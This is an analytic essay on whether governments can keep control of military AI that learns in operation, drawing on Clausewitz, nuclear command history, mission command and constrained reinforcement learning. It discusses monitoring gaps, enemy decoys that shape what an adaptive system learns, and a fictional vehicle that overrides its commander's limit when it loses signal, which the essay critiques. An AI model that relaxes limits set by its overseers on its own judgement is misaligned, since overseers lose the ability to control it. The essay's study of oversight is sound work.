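# Political control of military AI that learns in operation: objectives, constraints and oversight

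## What political control is, and how military systems learn

Political control of the armed forces is the ability of a country's legitimate political leaders to decide what those forces use violence for, to set limits on its use, and to change course or stop. Governments developed this control over soldiers, whom a commander can order, question and punish. Some newer military systems contain artificial intelligence (AI) that can learn from what it encounters in service and change its behaviour. A few weeks after a ministry has tested and approved an adaptive system of this kind, the system may behave differently at the front from how it behaved in testing. Officers, engineers, lawyers and political theorists disagree about whether political leaders can keep their authority over such systems.

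An invented case shows the difficulty. An automated battery of interceptor missiles guards a power station surrounded by a suburb, with open fields beyond. In the first days of an enemy offensive, the battery fires at every small drone as soon as its radar detects one, about eight kilometres away, and the wreckage falls on the fields. The enemy then begins to send mostly decoys, which are cheap foam airframes without warheads. After a week, the battery waits until a drone is two kilometres away, where the battery's cameras can tell a decoy from a weapon, and fires only at the weapons. It uses far fewer missiles and the power station is still running, but the wreckage now falls on the suburb.

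No one clearly decided on that change. The crew left the battery switched on, and their commander gave no new order. The engineers had written the learning procedure months earlier, without this suburb in mind. The ministry had bought the battery based on tests in which it fired at eight kilometres. The enemy may have done more than any of them to bring about the change, since its decoys supplied the experience from which the battery learned. Yet people expect a government to make, or at least know about, this sort of trade-off between ammunition and the safety of residents.

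### Policy, purpose and orders

The classic account of why such choices belong to governments comes from *On War*, an unfinished book by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. It was published from 1832, after his death. Clausewitz held that war is a continuation of policy by other means. A state goes to war for a reason that lies outside the war, and that reason should govern how much force it uses, against whom and for how long. He distinguished the political purpose, which is what the state wants to gain by the war, from the military aim, which is what its forces must achieve to gain it. For example, a state whose purpose is to recover a province may have the aim of defeating the army that occupies it. Clausewitz wrote that war has its own grammar but not its own logic, meaning that politicians have to respect the technical rules of combat but decide what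 the combat is for.

A military aim can conflict with the political purpose of a war. In Korea in 1951, General Douglas MacArthur wanted to defeat the Chinese forces and pressed to bomb their bases across the border in Manchuria. This made sense as a military aim, but President Harry Truman's purpose was to hold South Korea without starting a general war with China and the Soviet Union. Truman dismissed MacArthur that April.

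Clausewitz thought that policy directs war, but that war also influences policy. He wrote that policy must adapt to the means it has chosen, and that the course of the fighting may change the purpose itself. His account therefore leaves plenty of room for learning from the battlefield, as long as the government is the one revising the policy. Later historians, including John Keegan, have denied that war generally works like this, but far fewer people reject it as a standard for how elected governments should relate to their armies.

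A cabinet states the political purpose, usually in general words, but a soldier at a launcher receives only orders derived from it. The defence minister and senior commanders derive military aims from the purpose, field commanders turn those aims into missions with a place and a time, and staff officers and lawyers write rules of engagement, which state when and how units may use force. Air defence uses a compact version of these rules. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander above the battery sets the status, sometimes for political reasons, such as airliners still flying. In the invented case, the battery moved from something like "free" to something like "tight" although no commander had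 changed the status.

Some information is lost at each step down this chain. The crew knows the status but may know little of the cabinet's reasons for it. Armies can tolerate this loss because the people at the bottom can guess what their leaders want, ask about an order that seems to make no sense, and report that the situation has changed.

### Objectives, constraints and oversight

Leaders and the people who act for them can control a machine in three ways. They can set its objective, the result it works towards, which engineers may write as a score to maximise and a commander may give as an instruction in words. They can impose constraints, limits the system must respect even when breaking them would serve the objective. They can also exercise oversight by having people watch the system, approve or correct what it does, or stop it. In human command, the rough equivalents are the mission,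 the rules of engagement and the supervision of subordinates.

For the battery, the objective might be to keep drones off the power station using as few missiles as possible. A constraint might forbid it to fire at any aircraft that broadcasts a civilian identification signal. Oversight might be an officer with a screen and a stop switch. All three could have worked as intended throughout the week of decoys. The battery met its objective better than before. It broke no constraint, because nobody had thought to write one about where wreckage falls. The officer saw fewer launches and an intact plant, and had no reason to use the switch. The legal review that many states carry out on a new weapon would have ended before the first decoy arrived.

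### How a machine learns

A modern AI model is in essence a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, which engineers call parameters. A small image-recognition network has a few million of them. Training is the process of setting these numbers. To teach a network to recognise tanks, a program feeds it a picture that a person has labelled, compares the network's answer with the label, and works out for each parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It then moves every parameter a little in the better direction:

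new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error)

After millions of these small corrections, the network usually recognises tanks in new pictures, provided the pictures resemble those in its training data. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like, and extracting one from the parameters is very hard.

Where nobody can supply labels, the program can try out actions and score the results, a method called reinforcement learning. A very simple score is enough to produce the battery's change of behaviour. Let *c* be the cost of one interceptor, *V* the damage that a real weapon would do to the plant, and *p* the chance that a given radar track is a real weapon. An early shot is worth its cost when

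*p* × *V* > *c*

If the designers count a hit on the plant as equal to five interceptors, an early shot is worth taking whenever *p* is above one in five. On the first day, nine tracks in ten are weapons, so firing early scores much better than waiting. After a week of decoys, only one in ten is a weapon, and waiting for the cameras scores better, at least if late shots hit as reliably as early ones. Experience changed only *p*, while *V* and *c*, which people chose, stayed the same. The formula does not include the residents of the suburb, so a more accurate estimate of *p* could leave them worse off.

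### Forms of adaptation

A system's behavior at any moment depends on its parameters, its sensor input, and anything it has stored from earlier. It can change through each of these, at very different speeds.

**A frozen model** has parameters that no longer change once a force has fielded it. Most AI systems are frozen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. A battery with a frozen model and no other means of adapting would have kept firing at decoys until its missiles ran out. A frozen system's accuracy can still drift from what testers measured, because the enemy changes its paint, vehicles or tactics and the model does not adjust. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists drift, opacity and shifts of behaviour in response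 to new inputs among the traits that separate weapons built on machine learning from older rule-based ones. Drift in a frozen model may take days or years. The crew can notice that misses are increasing, and testers can repeat the same trial on the same model and compare the results.

As of June 2025, drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine could carry out pre-trained tasks but still needed people to modify and train the model before they could work in new or complex surroundings, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

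**Retraining between missions** is the organised form of that work. The parameters change all at once, when a developer releases a new version, and the pace depends on how fast people can collect data, train, test and distribute. Ukraine has the best-documented effort. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, its Ministry of Defence describes a platform called Avengers Labs with five million labelled battlefield frames. Most of them come from DELTA, the country's combat-management software, and the ministry keeps adding more. The ministry says a detection system trained on this material processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. It names two common uses for the resulting models. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone flies the final approach itself. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area,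 finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which does not specify whether a person approves the strike.

The number of people who can produce new versions is growing quickly. In March 2026, Kyiv offered allies the use of its constantly updated battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were training models on a related service, the Brave1 Dataroom (Ukrainian Ministry of Defence, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). In August, Britain signed an agreement for access to the Avengers database (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*).

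Russia has a product for the same purpose. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Mushtra-E, a kit from the drone maker Kronshtadt that automates the whole cycle of taking in new imagery, checking it, retraining the network and loading the result back onto the drones. It accepts only data from the user's own aircraft, and one of its three versions is for tactical units in the field. It is unclear whether any unit uses it. Kronshtadt has a record of announcing more than it delivers, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

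When a system is retrained, somebody releases the update. If retraining had changed the battery's behaviour, an investigator could find the engineer who shipped the new version on Thursday and compare that version with the old one. That helps only if an institution is checking for such changes. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that military rules for buying and maintaining equipment are written for hardware whose abilities stay the same throughout its service life, whereas a software update a week after delivery can greatly expand what a weapon does.

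**Learning in operation**, which lawyers also call in situ learning, removes the release step. The system updates its model from new data while in use, so its parameters may change from one hour to the next. The closest example in public military programmes comes from electronic warfare, the jamming and deceiving of enemy radar and radio. An aircraft's jammer traditionally carries a library of known radars with a countermeasure for each. It fails against radars that are not in the library or that can reprogram their own signals. In 2010 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited proposals for jammers that would learn to counter new radio threats in the field without waiting for laboratory technicians, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology*. This programme was called Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare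 (BLADE), and a sister programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, applied the idea to radar.

DARPA describes the radar version as a loop. The system picks out the unknown signal from among hostile, friendly and neutral ones, works out what threat the radar poses, generates and transmits a jamming signal, and checks the radar's emissions to see whether the jamming worked. This check lets the system learn, because it provides a score for each attempt within moments. Lockheed Martin (2016), one of the contractors, claimed after flight tests that year that BLADE could counter an advanced communications threat in "minutes, not months". DARPA's *BLADE* page lists that programme as complete. The radar programme entered a third phase, with plans to move the technology onto fifth-generation fighter jets, according to I-Connect007's *BAE Systems Extends Cognitive Electronic Warfare Development for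 DARPA*.

It is hard to say how much of this learning is now in service. Public accounts come mostly from the agency and its contractors, and they describe goals more than results. They also do not make clear whether a jammer changes its parameters in flight or keeps them fixed and searches through possible signals. Even for the later systems with the clearest public record, that record does not show learning in flight. Deepwave (2026) supplies hardware for "cognitive" threat sensing that the US Air National Guard has deployed on its F-16s, but its announcement covers identifying and ranking threats and does not mention learning in flight. Soha's *L3Harris và Shield AI trình diễn hệ thống AI tự điều khiển*, a Vietnamese news report on an American flight test, describes software that rerouted drones around electronic threats in real time, but a model with fixed parameters can also respond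 to new data in this way.

An operator may notice only that the enemy radar has gone quiet. Specialists could reconstruct more from the logs after landing, if the system records its own changes. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an opponent can also use camouflage, deception and jamming to distort what an adaptive system observes, and so plant weaknesses in how it adapts. In the invented case, the enemy could have sent the decoys to train the battery to hold its fire, rather than to exhaust its missiles.

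**An AI agent that adapts through memory and context** changes its behaviour while its parameters stay fixed. Such an agent is a language model with access to tools, which let it carry out a task in many steps. At each step the model works from its context, a body of text that holds the instructions, any documents and the results of earlier steps. It can also save notes to a file and load them again later. New text changes its behaviour within seconds. An agent in charge of the battery might write on Wednesday that small, slow tracks from the north-east have all been decoys and that it should hold fire until camera range, and then follow that note every day afterwards. A supervisor can read this change in plain language, unlike a change in parameters, but only by opening the file. Tests of the model before fielding cannot cover notes that the agent has not yet written.

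Public descriptions place these agents in staff work. In Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", AI agents plan, test and execute actions in several steps and offer commanders courses of action. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the company and finds it unclear where such agents would fall under the Pentagon's categories. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in their survey of military AI up to 2024, list Scale AI's Defense Llama, a language model for command tasks, as demonstrated but not yet deployed.

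**Groups of machines that adjust to one another** can show new behaviour even though no single machine has learned anything, because each machine's fixed model responds to what the others are doing. Russia's V2U attack drone is the leading example. In Bondar's account, it runs YOLOv5, an openly available image-recognition network that its makers trained beforehand, and flies in groups of six or seven. When air defences shoot one down, the others scatter and regroup. The drones may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though Bondar presents this as an inference from footage.

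In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after encountering a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar interprets this as group-level decision-making, but V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the following two months still carried mobile-network modems, so an operator may have been involved. The drones that Ukraine recovered that autumn had no modem. A group of these drones can change its behaviour within seconds, and the people under attack are best placed to notice.

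### Autonomy without learning

Whether a military system learns is separate from how much it may do without an operator. Specialists describe the latter by the human's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each target. With a human on the loop, the system can attack unaided while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone has switched it on. Just Security matches these categories roughly to the "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" weapons of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

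Policy determines a weapon's level of autonomy as much as engineering does. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole attack by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each strike. Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous in the Pentagon's sense decades ago, even though it follows simple fixed rules. The model in DELTA is nearly the opposite, since people can retrain it repeatedly, and it helps them find targets without firing at anything.

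The two most widely reported drone cases of 2026 belong in the same category as the Harpy. According to a report published on 10 June, Ukrainian forces tested ten drones in a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no person involved in the final decision. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, quotes a drone maker on the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." According to Small Wars Journal, the claim's only source is the developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Ukraine officially forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. If the account is true, people still chose where and when to launch the drones, and nothing in it suggests that the drones'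 behaviour changed during the test.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better, because investigators had the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which draws on a *New York Times* investigation, reports that a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. Operators had sent the drone towards the station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks selected the aim point in the last stretch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and hit a wall above people who were sheltering. It had flown in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals.

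The computing modules from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code that listed which kinds of object to attack. People had written that list before take-off. The evidence suggests that the model was trained before it was loaded, and the investigators found no sign of learning in flight. Homeland Security Newswire likewise treats both cases as machines taking over parts of targeting, not as AI adapting to battlefield data.

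Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around the city's propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If this works, drones with that model will fail to recognize the tanks until someone in Russia obtains pictures of them in disguise, retrains the network and loads it onto new drones.

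## The view that learning machines can be commanded like subordinates

Some engineers, officers and lawyers think political leaders can control learning machines much as governments controlled distant fleets before the telegraph. An admiral carried written orders setting out what ministers wanted and what they forbade, and months could pass before they learned how he had used them. Few people would say that such fleets were outside political control. In their view, leaders keep control by deciding what a force is for, how far it may go and who answers for the result. They can leave the choice of means to a subordinate, who may change those means with experience. An air-defence battery that learns to hold its fire until it can recognise decoys would then resemble a lieutenant who learns to do the same.

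### Civilian principals and military agents

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. When a shop owner hires a manager, the owner is the principal and the manager is the agent. The manager may prefer an easier day to a higher profit, and he knows better than the owner how many customers came in. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver applied this model to civilian leaders and their armed forces. Officers may have different goals than the politicians they serve, and they know much about a campaign that the politicians cannot see. Feaver calls it "working" when officers do what civilians want, and "shirking" when they follow their own preferences. Under this definition, a general who pursues an aim that the president has rejected is shirking even if he fights hard and well.

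Civilians respond with monitoring and punishment. They can read reports, send inspectors or insist on approving individual targets. All of this costs time and attention, and the more it costs, the less closely they are likely to watch, as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes in its summary of the theory. In a much simplified form, an officer who cares only about the consequences for himself will obey when

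*q* × *s* > *g*

Here *g* is what he gains by going his own way, *q* is the chance that civilians find out, and *s* is what he would lose if punished. Truman could dismiss MacArthur because he knew what MacArthur was doing and was willing to accept the political damage of removing him. Punishment is less certain than the formula suggests. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare MacArthur's case with that of General Colin Powell, whom President Bill Clinton left in his post even though Powell had helped to defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

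On this account, political control is a matter of degree. Leaders tolerate some disobedience and error because eliminating all of it would not be worthwhile. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this point to AI systems, where monitoring reduces the losses from delegation but does not eliminate them. Supporters of machine delegation can fairly reply to their critics that a learning weapon need only be as controllable as governments already require generals to be.

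The theory also helps explain what went wrong with the battery that guards the power station. The battery's score counted interceptors and hits on the plant, but the ministry also cared about the people in the suburb. The battery also had an estimate of how many drones were decoys, which the ministry did not have. A principal in that position might require a report whenever the average firing distance changed by more than a quarter. Such a report would take almost no effort, and the ministry would have heard of the change within the week.

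Closer monitoring can have side effects when the agents are people. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected commanders who saw that they were losing autonomy to bargain with the president over how many forces to commit. A battery will not bargain, but the service that operates it still may.

### Coded locks and advance authority

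Nuclear weapons forced governments to think harder about delegation than any earlier weapon had. In his Senate testimony, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) described an "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one demand tend to make the other harder to meet.

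States have used two kinds of control, which *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) distinguishes by what happens when the leader cannot give orders. Under assertive control, the force cannot fire without input from the centre, so it fails safe. Under delegative control, the people who hold the weapons can use them if the leader is dead or out of reach, so the force "fails deadly".

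The permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon itself, is the main instrument of assertive control. Around 1960, American nuclear bombs were mounted on allied aircraft in Europe with very little supervision. At a German airfield, inspectors found a loaded plane with a German pilot in the cockpit. Its only guard was an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, President John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to European allies until plans for locks were under way. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, American as well as allied.

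The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order and a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock on a nuclear weapon might do: stop a lone "psychotic", satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis or battle, and defeat an organised group that had seized the weapon. He thought the available hardware could not fully do the last. He added that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency leaders could release it to the officer in the field. The lock therefore let the president decide how far down to delegate, and change his mind later. Supporters of machine delegation want something similar for learning systems, with engineers building the limits into the machine.

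President Dwight Eisenhower had chosen to delegate a few years earlier, authorising senior commanders in May 1957 to use nuclear weapons when there was no time to reach him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows how closely Eisenhower supervised the wording. The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and major assaults on large American forces abroad, but not minor clashes. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or his successor. Only six or seven commanders were to read the text, and each had to certify that he had shown it to nobody else.

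Eisenhower chose the circumstances, the recipients and when the power returned to him, so it is hard to call this an abdication. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers give one argument for such advance authority, known as predelegation, which is that a president can make it as narrow or as broad as he likes while keeping the legal chain of command intact.

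The main danger of giving a commander advance authority is that he must hold everything he needs to issue a valid order, so he can make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. A coded lock whose code stays in Washington would defeat the purpose of granting authority in advance. The president therefore depends on the commander's integrity, and commanders did not always share the president's preferences. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The declassified parts of Eisenhower's instructions, by contrast, deal with attacks that have already begun.

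Narang argues that every nuclear state gives its forces the ability to fire at some point, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. Pakistan, for example, probably keeps tight central control in peacetime but would loosen it early in a war with India, for fear of losing its communications. A government could set similar conditions for a machine, allowing it to fire more freely while an attack is under way and the link to headquarters is down, then automatically restoring the old limits.

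The nuclear precedent is weaker support than it looks because Eisenhower delegated to people. In 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, then the deputy defence secretary, to brief them so that they would agree on "the letter and the spirit" of the instructions. Feaver told the Senate that engineers had been able to build a launch system without humans for decades, and that every generation of leaders had thought this extremely foolhardy. Supporters can answer that an interceptor missile is not a hydrogen bomb. Feaver and Geers themselves expect some automated response to cyberattacks, which can do their damage before any commander reacts. They think such a response should be easy to authorise in advance when it is purely defensive.

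Even defensive fire can be politically sensitive. American nuclear air-defence missiles would have exploded largely over the United States and Canada. When Eisenhower discussed the danger to allies in 1958, he cited Clausewitz on war as a political act and said that civil authorities would naturally seek control. A government has a similar reason to consider the residents living where the battery's wreckage falls.

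### Intent and bounds

Mission command is the military's theory of how to direct people who are out of sight. A superior states the intent and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose battles had grown too large and fast for one man to run. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, credit Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke with giving commanders general directives instead of detailed orders and encouraging them to think for themselves. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Military Decision-Making Process* quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who compared the arrangement to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve his superior's intent and the superior gives him wide freedom in how to do so.

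Writers in this tradition also warn against choosing too many means from above. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that modern networks, which can show a distant headquarters what a single squad sees, tempt leaders to move units like chess pieces. A minister who picks every target may have less control over the war as a whole because he has less time to think about its purpose. Feaver describes a related "paradox of control" in nuclear forces, where overly tight rules led subordinates to invent work-arounds that their superiors did not know about or understand.

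In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues make the fullest recent case for extending mission command to machines. They offer it as a replacement for "meaningful human control", the demand that people understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it slows down autonomous systems, which armies buy for their speed. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), a Breaking Defense essay, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University add that by the time a human is asked for final approval, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the human a narrow choice. They would build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, with slow-changing goals and policy limits constraining fast-changing tactical responses.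 They describe this scheme with curves and weights but give no worked example.

Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional example. A commander must send a badly wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander chooses a partly concealed one. He orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if any deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down. This adds 2 to 3%, so it needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to message the commander but has no signal, and it takes the detour anyway, which the commander later approves.

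The story is meant to show mission command working well, and for a human driver it probably would. It is less reassuring as a model of political control, because the vehicle treated its commander's limit as something it could relax when the mission's purpose seemed to require it. Eisenhower's commanders also gained freedom when communications failed, but he had written down in advance how much, whereas the vehicle inferred its extra freedom from the commander's general intent. That inference was harmless with a 7% detour, but a government would be unlikely to accept it if the limit concerned where missiles may land. Intent can guide a machine within its limits, but some limits must hold even when the machine calculates that breaking them would serve the intent.

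The vehicle also shows autonomy more than learning. It changes its plan during the journey and only afterwards reviews the mission to improve its own systems. Hepworth and colleagues also expect machines to divide their missions and hand the parts to other machines. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes the obvious safeguard that no machine in such a chain may pass on more authority than it received.

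### A fixed goal and a learned method

Learning raises a difficulty that mission command does not address. A commander may know how a learning system behaves today but not how it will behave next month. Zena Assaad, an engineer who also worked on the mission-command proposal, and the legal scholar Tim McFarland respond by distinguishing between optimising a behaviour and modifying it. They argue that a learning system improves how it pursues a goal while the goal stays the same.

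Their example is a weapon built to locate and shoot targets. It learns from experience that it hits a moving vehicle more often if it aims slightly ahead, adjusting for the vehicle's distance and speed. Nobody programmed that correction, and the weapon's designers might not have predicted it. But its task is still to locate and shoot targets, and an officer who understood that task on the first day would still understand it. The same reasoning applies to the air-defence battery, where experience changed only the estimate of how many tracks were real weapons.

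Contrary to a common fear, a weapon that learns need not eventually choose new purposes. But it can keep its goal and still learn to put civilians at greater risk, as the battery did when it moved the wreckage from the fields to the suburb over the week. Assaad and McFarland therefore count learning as mere optimisation only if it does not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour. A locate-and-shoot weapon must not learn, for example, to engage targets closer to civilians than its original legal review assumed, even if it would hit more of them. Learning that increases the danger to civilians would call for a new review. The battery's learning went beyond optimisation by that test, so this condition provides much of the protection that the fixed goal seemed to provide.

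William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, thinks it legally and ethically acceptable for a weapon to learn to recognise civilians and other protected people more reliably, but unacceptable for it to learn to exceed preset limits that reflect the law of targeting. For the cases in between, he wants testers to establish how the learning process is limited and whether all its possible results would comply with the law. His distinction matches ordinary military practice. Rules of engagement usually limit the force soldiers may use, and a lieutenant may often use less but may not authorise himself to use more.

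In terms of sets, the rule is that every attack the weapon would make after learning must be one it was allowed to make before. This is easy to check for a limit such as a boundary on a map, but much harder for a limit that depends on recognition. A rule that permits attacks only on military vehicles keeps the same wording while learning changes what the weapon classifies as a military vehicle. After a month over farmland, a weapon might be more accurate on average because it mistakes fewer buses for troop carriers, yet be more dangerous to farmers because it mistakes more tractors for rocket launchers.

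Allowing a battery to learn only to fire less also carries a risk, because an enemy can use enough decoys to train it to let a real attack through. In Feaver's terms, Boothby's rule protects "never" but somewhat weakens "always". A government may well accept that risk for a weapon that targets people but refuse it for one that defends a power station.

### How far the comparison holds

The threat of dismissal or imprisonment has no effect on a machine, so *s* is zero in the formula for obedience. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Military Decision-Making Process* adds a concern about justice, since a court can convict a commander but not a robot. A government can still punish the people around the machine, which makes the loss smaller than it seems. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous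 weapons do harm, and argues that superiors can bear moral responsibility because they are in command. But punishing a commander for behaviour that nobody could have foreseen would be unfair, and it would mainly teach other commanders to leave the system switched off.

Most machines also lack the private ambitions that punishment is meant to restrain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but warns that they can still behave in ways their users did not want. Designers choose how the machine is rewarded for each action, so they can try to remove any incentive to disobey. The difficulty is then in writing down what leaders want, including things that no human officer would need to be told.

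Officers fill such gaps from a shared background. *Principled Agents* finds that the American services interpret ambiguous policy through their own cultures, so even human agents can read the same order differently. But a lieutenant knows without being told that his government wants to avoid dropping wreckage on its own people. In a paper for AUSA, the US Army's professional association, the security scholar Robert Bunker objects that theorists devised mission command for humans, and that machines do not understand honour or self-sacrifice, as AUSA reports. Drawing on Bunker's work, Hepworth and colleagues rule out mutual trust between commander and machine, but give a mixed verdict on whether machines can follow a commander's intent. They also warn that soldiers may imagine a bond with a machine. A supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant may seem loyal, when it does so only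 because a quirk in its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data.

In other respects a machine is easier to control than an officer. A ministry can copy it and run the copies through thousands of simulated attacks, which it cannot do with an officer. If 3,000 independent trials produce no forbidden shot, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of forbidden shots in similar attacks is below one in 1,000. After an accident, investigators can also examine the machine's logs and stored parameters, although they may struggle to interpret the parameters. Engineers can restore an earlier version if a new one behaves badly.

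All of these advantages are greatest when the model is frozen or changes only between missions. Once a battery has updated itself in operation, the 3,000 trials describe an earlier version. If a hundred batteries learn separately, they become different systems and each needs its own tests, whereas identical copies would share any flaw. Saving versions frequently and repeating trials can recover some of these advantages, if the learning is slow enough for testers to keep up.

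Restoring an old version can also undo useful learning. If engineers returned the battery at the power station to its first-day settings, it would again drop wreckage on the fields and waste missiles on decoys. The ministry would then have to choose between those outcomes itself, if someone had told it about the change.

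## How objectives and constraints are built into a learning system

The battery dropped wreckage on the suburb because its score did not include harm to the people who lived there. Engineers could have accounted for that harm in two ways. They could subtract points for it, so that the learning procedure trades harm against drones shot down, or they could set a limit on harm and have the procedure find the best behaviour within it. Somebody has to choose the size of the penalty or the limit. Engineers can also place limits outside the learning software, where they block certain actions whatever the battery has learned.

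### Rewards, caps and penalty weights

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system might meet. (The word has nothing to do with government policy here.) Engineers call the score for each action a reward, and the program adjusts the policy to raise the total. For a day of air defence with *n* steps, it looks for the policy π that maximises

*R*(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ]

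Here *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, *r*₂ the reward at the second, and so on, and E is the average over the possible chance events and enemy actions that day. If the battery earns one point for each drone it destroys, *R*(π) is the expected number of drones it destroys per day.

The constrained form keeps a second total. Let *k*₁ be the cost at the first step, which is one if the battery fires at something it should have spared, such as a light aircraft with people on board, and zero otherwise. The program now maximises *R*(π) subject to

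*K*(π) = E[*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ] ≤ *d*

where *K*(π) is the expected number of wrongful engagements per day and *d* is the cap. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard treatment of such problems.

A penalty can replace the cap. The program then maximises the single score *R*(π) − *w* × *K*(π), where the penalty weight *w* is the number of intercepts needed to offset one wrongful engagement.

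Suppose the battery can learn only three firing policies:

| Policy | Intercepts per day | Expected wrongful engagements per day | Score at *w* = 2 | Score at *w* = 20 | Score at *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.01 | 5.98 | 5.80 | 5.00 |
| B | 8 | 0.05 | 7.90 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| C | 9 | 0.30 | 8.40 | 3.00 | −21.00 |

With no constraint, the battery learns C, which shoots down the most drones but also makes about two wrongful engagements a week. C makes one more intercept than B and 0.25 more wrongful engagements, so it scores better than B only if the weight is below 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4. B makes two more intercepts than A and 0.04 more wrongful engagements, so it scores better than A only if the weight is below 2 ÷ 0.04, or 50. The battery learns B at any weight between 4 and 50, and A at any higher weight. A cap of 0.10 rules out C, so the battery learns B, while a cap of 0.02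 also rules out B and leaves A.

An engineer can work out these figures but has no special standing to say which policy is right. Over a hundred days, policy B stops 200 more drones than policy A but fires at four more innocent aircraft. Whether stopping 50 more drones justifies one such mistake depends on what the drones would have hit, who is in the aircraft, and what the public or a neighbouring state would tolerate. If nobody asks the ministers, the engineer makes this judgement for them by setting the weight at 20.

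Setting a cap requires the same political judgement, though the judgement is less visible. A ministry that sets the cap at 0.02 gives up two intercepts a day compared with policy B, and the people who depend on the power station bear the consequences. Ministers also need to know that these figures are averages. If mistakes happen independently, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement in a month under policy B is nearly four in five, so a minister who approves it should expect to explain one.

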